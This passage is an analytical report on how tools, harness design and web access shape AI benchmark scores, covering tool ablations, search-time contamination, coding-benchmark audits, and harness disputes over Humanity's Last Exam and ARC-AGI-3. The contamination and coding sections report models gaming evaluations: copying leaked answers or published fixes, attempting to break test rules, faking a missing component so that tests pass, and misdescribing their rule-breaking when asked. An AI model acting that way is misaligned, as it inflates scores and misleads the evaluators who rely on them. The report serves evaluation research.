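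The researchers compared each agent with two tool-free alternatives. For the first, the tool-free condition, they ran the same agent with a prompt that forbade it to write code. For the second, they trained a separate model on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, after rewriting the examples to remove the tool calls. The second comparison shows what similar training can achieve without tools, but it does not test the same model with and without them.

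At least one of the two tool-free alternatives solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. This comparison somewhat favors the tool-free side, which gets two attempts at each problem from two different models.

Comparing each agent with its own tool-free version avoids this problem. Among the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, 9.3% changed from wrong without tools to right with them, and 9.4% changed from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. The gains and losses almost cancel, although nearly a fifth of DeepEyesV2's results on these questions changed.

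The average also hides differences between benchmarks. Tools raised DeepEyesV2's score from 33.1% to 41.5% on TreeBench, a test of detailed image understanding, and lowered it from 43.1% to 37.8% on WeMath, a test of visual maths problems. Its tools can matter, but the evidence is that the agent often calls them when it doesn't need to, and that many of its calls don't fix the errors they should.

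### The call and its result

Guo and colleagues also tested which part of a tool call affects the answer. They edited the agents' existing runs and had the model write a final answer from each edited version. In the format-only condition, they kept the agent's program but replaced its result with an empty placeholder. In the result-only condition, they removed the program and kept the result. If a tool helps by supplying information, the result-only version should preserve most of the benefit.

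On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with its tools and 83.3% without them. When it had the program it wrote but not the result, it scored 87.1%, so most of the gain from tools remained. With only the result, it scored 80.2%. One possible explanation is that writing a program works as a form of reasoning, because it makes the model spell out which parts of the chart matter. Another is that DeepEyesV2 learned in training to answer after writing code, and does worse when that pattern is missing.

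Thyme's behaviour depended slightly more on the result of a tool call than on the program in it, but neither made much difference on ChartQA, where the model's four scores were all between 87.1% and 87.7%.

These experiments cover two small agents on benchmarks where a model can often see the answer without enlarging the image. A test where the answer depends on tiny details would give the tools more chance to help. Still, the ChartQA result shows that a higher score with tools isn't enough to conclude that the tools supplied useful information.

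### What happens when the tool descriptions go

Evaluators usually disable a tool by removing it from the list the model reads. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, tested this in two harnesses, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, by removing the tool descriptions and related instructions and leaving the rest of the harness in place. In each harness, they ran two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.6, on both AIME 26, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

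Removing the descriptions lowered the average score in three of the four combinations for ZeroClaw but raised it in three of the four for OpenCode. Both harnesses ran the same models and questions, so whether tools helped depended largely on the harness.

Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode gives the clearest example. The researchers ran each AIME problem four times, for a total of 120 attempts:

| Condition | Correct attempts | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
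|---|---|---|---|
| With tool descriptions | 104 of 120 | 86.7% | 30 of 30 |
| Without tool descriptions | 116 of 120 | 96.7% | 29 of 30 |

Without the tool descriptions, Kimi solved 29 of the 30 problems on all four attempts and never solved the other one. With them, it solved every problem at least once but was less consistent. A student who asks once would therefore do better without the tools, while someone who can make four attempts and recognize a correct answer would do slightly better with them.

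The difference of 12 correct attempts is better evidence than the difference of one problem, which could easily be luck. If Kimi solved the last problem a quarter of the time without tools, it would still fail four times in a row with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

Zhou and colleagues point out that their comparison changes the prompt and the available tools together. This problem affects nearly every experiment in this area. A tool's description may encourage the model to plan around calls, and the accompanying instructions may change the format of the answer. Without this text, the model may improve because its prompt is simpler, even if the tool itself was harmless. A model trained to use tools may also do worse without them because the new prompt is unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their tool-free condition.

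Disabling the tool but keeping the prompt doesn't fully solve this, because the model then wastes calls on a tool that doesn't work, as in the dummy-tool condition. An evaluator can get a better idea of the cause by running the model both with and without the tool descriptions. If accuracy is low with the dummy tool and recovers when the descriptions are removed, the prompt or the failed calls caused the low accuracy, and the model didn't need the tool's output.

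### One model that gained nothing from the same records

The tools so far supplied calculations, web pages or views of an image. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) tested models on cancer cases with a tool whose only function was to return parts of a patient's chart. Without the tool, the models received the whole chart in the prompt, so the tool changed how they got the information but gave them no extra facts.

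Turk measured whether a model changes its treatment recommendations when a fact about the patient changes. For example, Turk deleted the record of an operation to remove a tumour. A model that had recommended treatment to follow the surgery should now recommend treatment for a patient who hasn't had it. Another language model gave a correct change 1, an acknowledgement without a change 0.5, and no change 0.

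On up to 100 such cases per model, five of six models improved when they read the chart through the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.3 points, GPT-5 gained 17.0, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 12.0, Grok 4.20 gained 6.0, and GPT-5.4-mini gained 2.5. The full charts were typically about 80,000 characters long, so an operation may have been easier to notice in a short section on procedures. The best score with the tool was still only 0.273 out of 1.

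GPT-5.4 scored 0.050 both with and without the tool. The tool helped it in nine cases, but losses in other cases cancelled out the gains. GPT-5.4 called the tool about as many times as the other models did and opened the section on procedures about as often, so a failure to find the information doesn't explain the result. Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 is less likely to revise its recommendations in response to new facts. It also came last when Turk tested all the kinds of change without tools.

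This explanation is plausible but unproven. Turk's edits sometimes changed one part of a chart while other parts still implied that the operation had taken place. Medical annotators judged 29 of the 49 surgery cases they checked to be incoherent. A model that noticed the contradiction and kept its original recommendation may have acted sensibly but would have scored zero. The other five models faced the same charts, so the contradictions alone don't explain why GPT-5.4 was different, but they could if GPT-5.4 was more likely to treat the edit as an error in the records. The tool condition also used a different prompt and limited how much text each call returned, so it is hard to attribute the other models' gains to the tool alone.

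### When tools help and when they cost accuracy

The results fit together better when the tool gain is written as corrections minus new errors. Let *a* be the model's accuracy without tools, *r* the share of its wrong answers that tools correct, and *s* the share of its right answers that tools spoil. Then

tool gain = (1 − a) × r − a × s

A tool raises a model's score only if *a*, the share of questions the model answers correctly without it, is below *r* / (*r* + *s*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers the tool corrects and *s* is the share of right answers it spoils. If a tool corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the break-even point is 75%. A model that scores 50% without the tool then gains 10 points, while a model that scores 90% loses 6 because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

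In the AlphaDiana experiments, Qwen3.5-27B solved 159 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions without a harness or tools. Each of three harnesses solved between 8 and 13 of the 39 questions the model alone had missed, but failed on between 18 and 36 of those it had solved, so the total fell each time. The harnesses corrected 21% to 33% of the model's errors and lost only 11% to 23% of its correct answers, but there were far more correct answers to lose. Together, the model alone and the three harnesses solved 175 questions, so a good method for choosing between their answers could score higher than the model alone.

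Tools help most when the model lacks information and can use them well enough to find it. BrowseComp shows this most clearly. GPT-4o got almost no answers right without browsing, and browsing corrected few of its errors because it searched badly, while Deep Research found many of the answers. A score can also rise because a search finds the test's answer key, but that doesn't show that the tool would help with a new question.

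Tools are redundant when the model can already do the work, as it could for most of the GSM8K problems it solved with the calculator. They reduce accuracy when a model calls them unnecessarily, phrases the request badly, stops after one step or misreads the result. The GSM8K losses are probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because the prompt required the calculator for all arithmetic. Chat products usually let the model decide when to use a tool, and a model that skips the calculator for easy sums avoids much of the loss.

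None of these ablations covers the strongest models of late 2026, and both *r* and *s* change as models improve. A newer model may spoil fewer right answers because it calls tools more selectively, but it also scores higher without tools. The gain from tools measured on last year's model could therefore be too high or too low for this year's, so an evaluator has to test the new model both with and without tools.

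## Benchmarks whose answers can be found online

A model with a search tool can score higher on a test by finding the questions or answers online while it takes the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. It differs from ordinary contamination, where the answers were already in the model's training data. Evaluators can't make a model forget what it learned in training, but they can stop it from looking things up, which is a strong reason to cut web access during a test.

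A score alone doesn't show whether a model found the benchmark's answers online. If two models each gain ten points from search, one may have read up on the subject while the other found a copy of the benchmark. Benchmark designers can't rule this out in advance. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that contamination is a property of one test run, because it depends on what the model could reach and what it did.

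### Scale AI's test with Hugging Face

Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks, looked for leaked answers on Hugging Face, where researchers share models and datasets. The owners of some benchmarks restrict downloads there, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies.

The researchers tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and logged every page the agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of the questions, the pages included a Hugging Face copy of the exam. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 2% and 4% on the science benchmark GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the leaked dataset, and submitted that instead.

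The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Later accounts have made the effect sound much larger. *Background*, part of a review by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that blocking Hugging Face lowered performance by about 15%, without mentioning that this applies only to the contaminated questions. Those questions made up 3.4% of the exam, so if the 15% means percentage points, the overall score fell by about half a point.

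The full effect is probably larger than half a point, since answers can also leak through other sites. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with an unrestricted search. Some of the newer pages may have contained copied answers, though others may just have had useful information. The rates also depend on the search engine. In the researchers' trials, the search tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never returned a Hugging Face link.

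### Three levels of leakage

Retrieving a page about a benchmark doesn't necessarily give a model the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a study from June 2026, therefore distinguish three levels:

1. **Benchmark metadata leakage.** The search results include addresses that point to benchmark material, such as a dataset's page or an exam-preparation site.
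2. **Question-context leakage.** A page the agent opens contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
3. **Explicit answer leakage.** A page the agent opens contains both the question and its answer.

They tested an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. The worst case was MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions that many websites have copied. The agent opened a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or nearly a quarter. Its tentative answers were right 19% of the time when it reached such a page and 79% one step later. The two milder levels did not consistently help, and on several benchmarks the agent did worse on questions where they occurred.

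The study reports that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the 77 questions with no detected leakage. The comparison assumes that those 77 questions were as hard as the rest. The agent saw an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, and getting all three right can account for at most two of the four points. On MedMCQA, leaving out the 507 questions with exposed answers lowers the score from 87% to about 85%. Four points is therefore a rough estimate and could easily be too high for this agent.

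On 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers made little difference. The gain could have been much larger on a harder test with the same leakage rate.

### Cursor's audit of coding runs

Coding benchmarks are especially exposed because many use bugs whose fixes are already public. SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from open-source projects. In each task, an agent gets the code as it was before a change and has to write the change itself, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for that older benchmark.

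Later in 2026, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* presented an audit by Cursor, which sells an AI coding product. Cursor had another model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. That model saw each problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had found it in the project's stored history, which mistakenly included later changes.

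Cursor then removed the stored history, blocked web access except to a short list of sites that supply software packages, and ran the tests again. It did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Pro, open access | Pro, restricted | Multilingual, open access | Multilingual, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
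| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | – | less than 1 point lower | 76.3 | 76.1 |

The audit counted the fixes Opus 4.8 retrieved, while the rerun measured how many tasks it could solve without open access. With open access, it solved about 637 tasks and retrieved the fix for 63% of them, or about 400. Restricting access lowered its score by only 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks. It could apparently have solved around three quarters of those 400 tasks on its own, although this is a rough estimate because results vary between runs. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have given it a score of 32%, far below what it could do alone.

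Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, found much the same. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds.

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark when access was restricted. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8's lead over it shrank from 14.8 points with open access to 6.0 with restricted access, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions disappeared.

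Opus 4.6 may still have looked for answers, however. *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (ProPakistani, 2026) reports that the company Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro and found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the stored fix in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. If Opus 4.6 behaved similarly in Cursor's tests, it must have been able to solve most of those tasks without the stored fix.

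Jain concludes that newer models look up answers far more often than older ones, but the evidence for a general trend is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1 and 4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, and GPT-5.5 lost no more than GPT-5.4. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, only 32 of 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site. Instructions also have an effect, since Cursor saw more attempts to look up answers when it told a model to keep working without stopping.

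Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding product, tested its own model, Composer 2.5, alongside competitors' models, and used the results to argue for private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench. However, Cursor also reported that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study, which makes it less likely that the company chose the method to make itself look good.

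### Much lower rates from two government institutes

CAISI searched its old test records for similar behaviour in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the review, report that models solved a task with a looked-up answer in at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified. People checked every success flagged by the AI tool that searched the records, but the tool could have missed others, so both figures are lower bounds.

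These averages combine models that behaved differently. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found two cases in 498 runs of OpenAI's o3 and none from the other models. On Cybench, it found three from GPT-5 and one from o3. Attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. AISI shows the rates of attempts in a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives them as 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Searching for solutions online was one common method, but the count also includes other violations, such as attacking a system outside the test. AISI uses the word "cheating" without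 implying that a model intended to deceive.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Fix retrieved, as judged by an AI auditor | Successful runs of one model | 63% |
| Hamin and Edelman, Cybench | Success through a looked-up answer | All stored runs, several models | at least 0.3% |
| Hamin and Edelman, SWE-bench Verified | Success through a looked-up answer | All stored runs, several models | at least 0.1% |
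| AISI | Any detected attempt to break the rules | All runs of each of five models | 7.8–14.1% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the problem grew from 0.1% to 63% in a year. The denominators differ, but that explains little of the gap with CAISI, since Cursor's figure is still about 55% when measured against all Opus 4.8 runs. The models are a bigger difference. CAISI's records came from 2025 and earlier models, and it had collected them for other purposes, with different numbers of runs per model. The tasks, instructions and detection methods also differed.

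AISI's rates include failed attempts, so they don't measure inflated scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no cheating that it missed in those results. An attempt rate can be high even when success is impossible. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, put the answers to coding tasks out of reach and found that nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest tasks.

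AISI found no link between a model's capability and how often it made such attempts. AISI thinks training methods matter a lot, which would fit the difference between the GPT and Claude models in Cursor's results.

### When looking things up is part of the job

Blocking web access during a test keeps a model from finding leaked answers, but it also removes the legitimate benefit of looking things up, which programmers, doctors and researchers do all the time. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats live web lookup as part of the capability under test. Jain also accepts that open access can be fair when a test is meant to measure how well an agent uses the information around a real project.

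CAISI replies that a programmer with a new bug can't copy the fix, because nobody has written it yet. This is convincing for new bugs, but people also run old software whose developers have since fixed the problem. For them, finding the published fix is the best thing an assistant could do. Opus 4.8's 87.1% is a reasonable estimate of its success on tasks like these when a fix is already online. The 73.0% is a better estimate for bugs that nobody has fixed, though it may still be too high if the model remembers some of the benchmark's fixes from training.

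Evaluators can limit web access without removing it entirely. They can use a blocklist, which names the sites a model may not reach, or an allow-list, which names the only sites it may reach. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes setting access by task. CAISI's agents mostly used the internet to install software packages, and on cybersecurity tasks they sometimes consulted documentation too. CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to let agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites.

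Blocklists keep more of the web available but only stop leaks that someone already knows about. Anthropic used a blocklist when it tested a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, but an improved detector later flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked these leaks and reran the questions, the agents got 8 of the 11 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of its 11 flagged questions right on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

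An allow-list is stricter, but it can still expose the answer if an approved site carries a newer version of the software with the bug already fixed. Dan and colleagues allowed agents to contact only the service that runs the model. Some agents that couldn't download a component they needed made a fake one, which would have passed the original tests. The researchers caught this by grading each solution in a fresh copy of the environment. Opus 5 scored 99.4% under these rules. That score isn't comparable with the 73.0% for Opus 4.8, because Scale AI had also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

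Another option is to let models search the web but ask questions whose answers aren't there in a convenient form. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact that was less than 90 days old when the researchers built the test. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. On BrowseComp, one model answered 44.5% of questions without tools when it had four attempts at each. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both.

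New questions only help for a while, however, and LiveBrowseComp is available on Hugging Face. Private questions stay useful for longer, but Angulo and colleagues warn that keeping them private doesn't hide the material they came from. An agent given a private question based on a published medical case can still find the case report.

Transcript review can catch leaks that the other measures miss. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found that agents could look up answers on all four of the agent benchmarks it used. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), it removed the leaked project histories, then had an AI judge and people review its runs, and found no significant problem. Reviewers need to see what the agent did, because its own account is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their rule-breaking, they described it as wrong less than half the time.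 Outsiders often can't review commercial research agents this way because, according to Wang and colleagues, these agents return a summary and a list of links instead of the full search record.

Evaluators should also tell the model which tools and sources it may use. CAISI realized it had never told models not to look up Cybench solutions online, so models that did had broken no stated rule. Its rule for another test was so broad that it banned research a human expert would normally do. CAISI rewrote the instructions for both tests. Evaluators also need to enforce their rules, because otherwise a model that obeys them can score lower than one that ignores them.

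Readers of a benchmark score need to know how the test was run. CAISI had been giving models internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and it learned only from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they had not. It wants benchmark documentation to specify what access a model should have. Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators publish each score with a short record of how they controlled for contamination, in which "unknown" is an acceptable entry.

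## Two scores for one model on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3

Some evaluators publish two scores for the same model and label each with the test conditions. On Humanity's Last Exam, one score is with tools and the other is without. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the model has no search engine or code interpreter for either score. The two scores differ because of what the model can remember from one move to the next in each case.

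### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions, built by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI. Each question has a known answer that is easy to check but "cannot be quickly answered by internet retrieval", as quoted in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. OpenAI's o1 had the best score at launch, 8.3%. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

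The exam measures what a model remembers and what it can work out, and when tools are allowed, it also measures how well the model does research. A question that no single search can answer may still be easier if the model can look up an unfamiliar term, read a paper and run a calculation. Because copies of the exam are online, a score with tools also depends on which sites the evaluator blocks.

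When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI published these tool-enabled scores:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 |

OpenAI's model came last, so the company doesn't seem to have picked the comparison to flatter itself. The gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 is 7.8 points, or about 195 questions on the full exam, which is too many to be luck, but it could come from differences in the test setup rather than the models. "With tools" can mean a search engine, a code interpreter or both, and companies can differ in the sites they block and the number of tokens they allow. On GAIA, changing only the harness moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 28 points. The table is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is the better model for these questions. The three Claude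 scores are easier to compare with one another, provided Anthropic used the same tools each time, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 are only about five questions apart.

Scores are even harder to interpret when the test conditions aren't labeled. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page in the AI product directory There's AI For That, ranks Kimi K2.6 first among the models of spring 2026 with 54.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 46.9% and GPT-5.5 with 41.4%. The page lists the condition for Kimi and GPT-5.5 as "CoT" (chain of thought), which means that the model reasoned in steps before answering, but it lists no condition for Opus 4.7. Kimi's 7.1-point lead over Opus could reflect a better model or a search tool that Opus didn't have.

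Comparisons over time have the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% in April and its GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% in September, a rise of about 16 points in under five months. If the April score is tool-free, an unknown part of that rise comes from Astra's use of tools. Measuring that part would require a tool-free score for Astra on the same test.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step a model gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by trying actions and watching how the grid changes.

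The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how few actions the model needs. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, it then calculated the median number of actions among players who finished it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the median for that level.

An average person would score below 100%, because half of those who finish a level need at least the median number of actions and some players don't finish. OpenAI estimates from the logs of the human games that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize keeps a "semi-private" set of other games for its official tests of commercial models.

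ARC Prize does not enable code execution or web search by default, and its policy is to declare any tool it allows. It leaves out search because a model could use it to send the hidden games out to the web, whereas the usual worry is that a model will find the answers online. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

### What the adapted setup changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to two features of ARC Prize's harness:

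1. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes.
2. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

Suppose the model works out on move 12 that a red tile opens a door, and plans to come back to it later. Unless that plan is in its notes, the model has to work it out again on move 13. A few hundred moves later, the record of what the tile did may also be gone.

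OpenAI reran the public ARC-AGI-3 games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. Compaction summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the start. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardized approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two sides also disagreed over whether ARC Prize had used an older style of API that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against Claude. Claude Opus 5 led at the time with 30.2%, but that score was for the semi-private games. OpenAI's 38.3% came from different games and a different harness, so we can't tell from these scores which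 model was better.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways and decided to report both results from then on. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls the common setup the Standard harness. It gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward any notes they write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each model's maker designed. For Astra, these are the two settings from July.

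The model can't look anything up or run a program in either setting. In the notation S(model, tools, harness, budget), the tools term is the same in both tests and the harness term changes. The difference between the two scores comes from memory and context handling, not from tools.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
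|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares 62.7% with 99.9%, the best score in each column, but these come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the difference ranges from 36 to 81 points. With the adapter, Astra scored almost as well at no reasoning effort as at the maximum. In the Standard harness, it needed a lot of reasoning to get past 50%, which makes sense if it had to work out the game again at every move.

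Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort. Private reasoning is lost between moves, so a model without it may put more of its thinking into the notes it keeps. This is only a guess, and chance may have played a part, since each setting was run only once.

Better memory also made the test cheaper. The adapter runs cost between $17,000 and $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs. All exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

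On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a rise of about 55 points in two months. Comparing Sol's score with Astra's 99.9% from the other setup exaggerates the rise to 92 points.

### Which model leads

A different model came first in each harness in ARC Prize's results from late 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Standard scores below and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. This must be its adapter score, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses only the two harnesses and Fable's Standard score is much lower.

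| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

Fable leads by about 11 points in the Standard harness, and Astra leads by about 2 with the adapters. Comparing Astra's 100% with the adapters to Fable's 81.2% in the Standard harness gives Astra a lead of about 19 points, which it has in neither setup.

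The adapter ranking is also much less certain than the Standard one. With its adapter, the older GPT-6 Astra varied by 3.2 points across effort settings, more than the gap between first and third place in the adapter ranking. All three models score so close to the maximum that there is little room for their scores to differ.

The adapter scores also help explain the Standard ones. If all three models can learn nearly every game when their memory works as their makers intended, then Gemini's Standard score of 49.8% is probably not due to the games themselves. The Standard harness seems mostly to measure how well a model plays when it has to rely on its own notes, which is a narrower skill than learning an unfamiliar game.

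### The same setup for everyone, or the best setup for each

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it compares models under the same conditions, and because a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. There are also practical reasons to use it, since not every developer uses a company's own memory features, and OpenAI itself warns developers away from its older API. A model that plays well only with its maker's settings may do poorly in someone else's software. The notes in the Standard harness can also be inspected, whereas ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning state that the adapter preserves for Astra.

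The argument against testing every model under identical conditions is that those conditions can suit one company's models better than another's. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. A harness without these features tests them in conditions they weren't trained for. OpenAI benefits from this argument because its recommended settings raise its scores, but ARC Prize's own runs have confirmed that the effect is large.

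It's harder to say whether the Standard harness is unfair to Astra compared with Fable. Fable may take better notes, in which case its lead is deserved, or the harness may happen to resemble the conditions in which Anthropic trains its models. Running both models in several common harnesses with different memory rules could help settle this. If Fable led in all of them, it would be more likely that Fable takes better notes. ZeroClaw and OpenCode gave conflicting results, which is a reason not to rely on any single harness.

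The adapter is closer to what users get, since OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. It's arguably also a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

The trouble with testing each model at its best is that the score then includes the work of the engineers who built the setup, and there's no obvious place to stop. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. This adds code execution, so it is a tool in the sense used here. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games, all from July 2026, show how far the setup can move a single model:

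| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games (%) |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's original harness | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's two memory settings | 38.3 |
| Schema | 95.4 |

The Schema score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Even so, Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's preferred settings was less than half of what it scored with a harness from outside the company. A buyer who took 38.3% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated what it could do.

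ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with code execution. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and leaves it out of the comparison with people, who had to play without tools.

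## Medical chatbot studies that switch browsing and plugins off

ARC Prize writes its own Standard harness, so it knows which tools a model has. Clinical researchers often have much less control. Many type their questions into the ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini website, copy the answers and have doctors grade them. OpenAI or Google supplies the harness, and the researchers can change only the settings that the website shows.

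Researchers usually turn the tools off to find out what the model can do by itself. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* (2026) describes a Chinese radiation oncology exam that chatbots took with browsing, memory, plugins and code execution disabled, "to assess intrinsic clinical knowledge". Others want a fair comparison with people. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* (2026), ChatGPT answered 120 questions from a Polish specialist exam without tools, to keep the conditions exam-like. Search would have given it an advantage over the 153 physicians who took the exam. ChatGPT-5 scored 79.2% and the physicians averaged 72.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

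### Twenty questions about recovering from surgery

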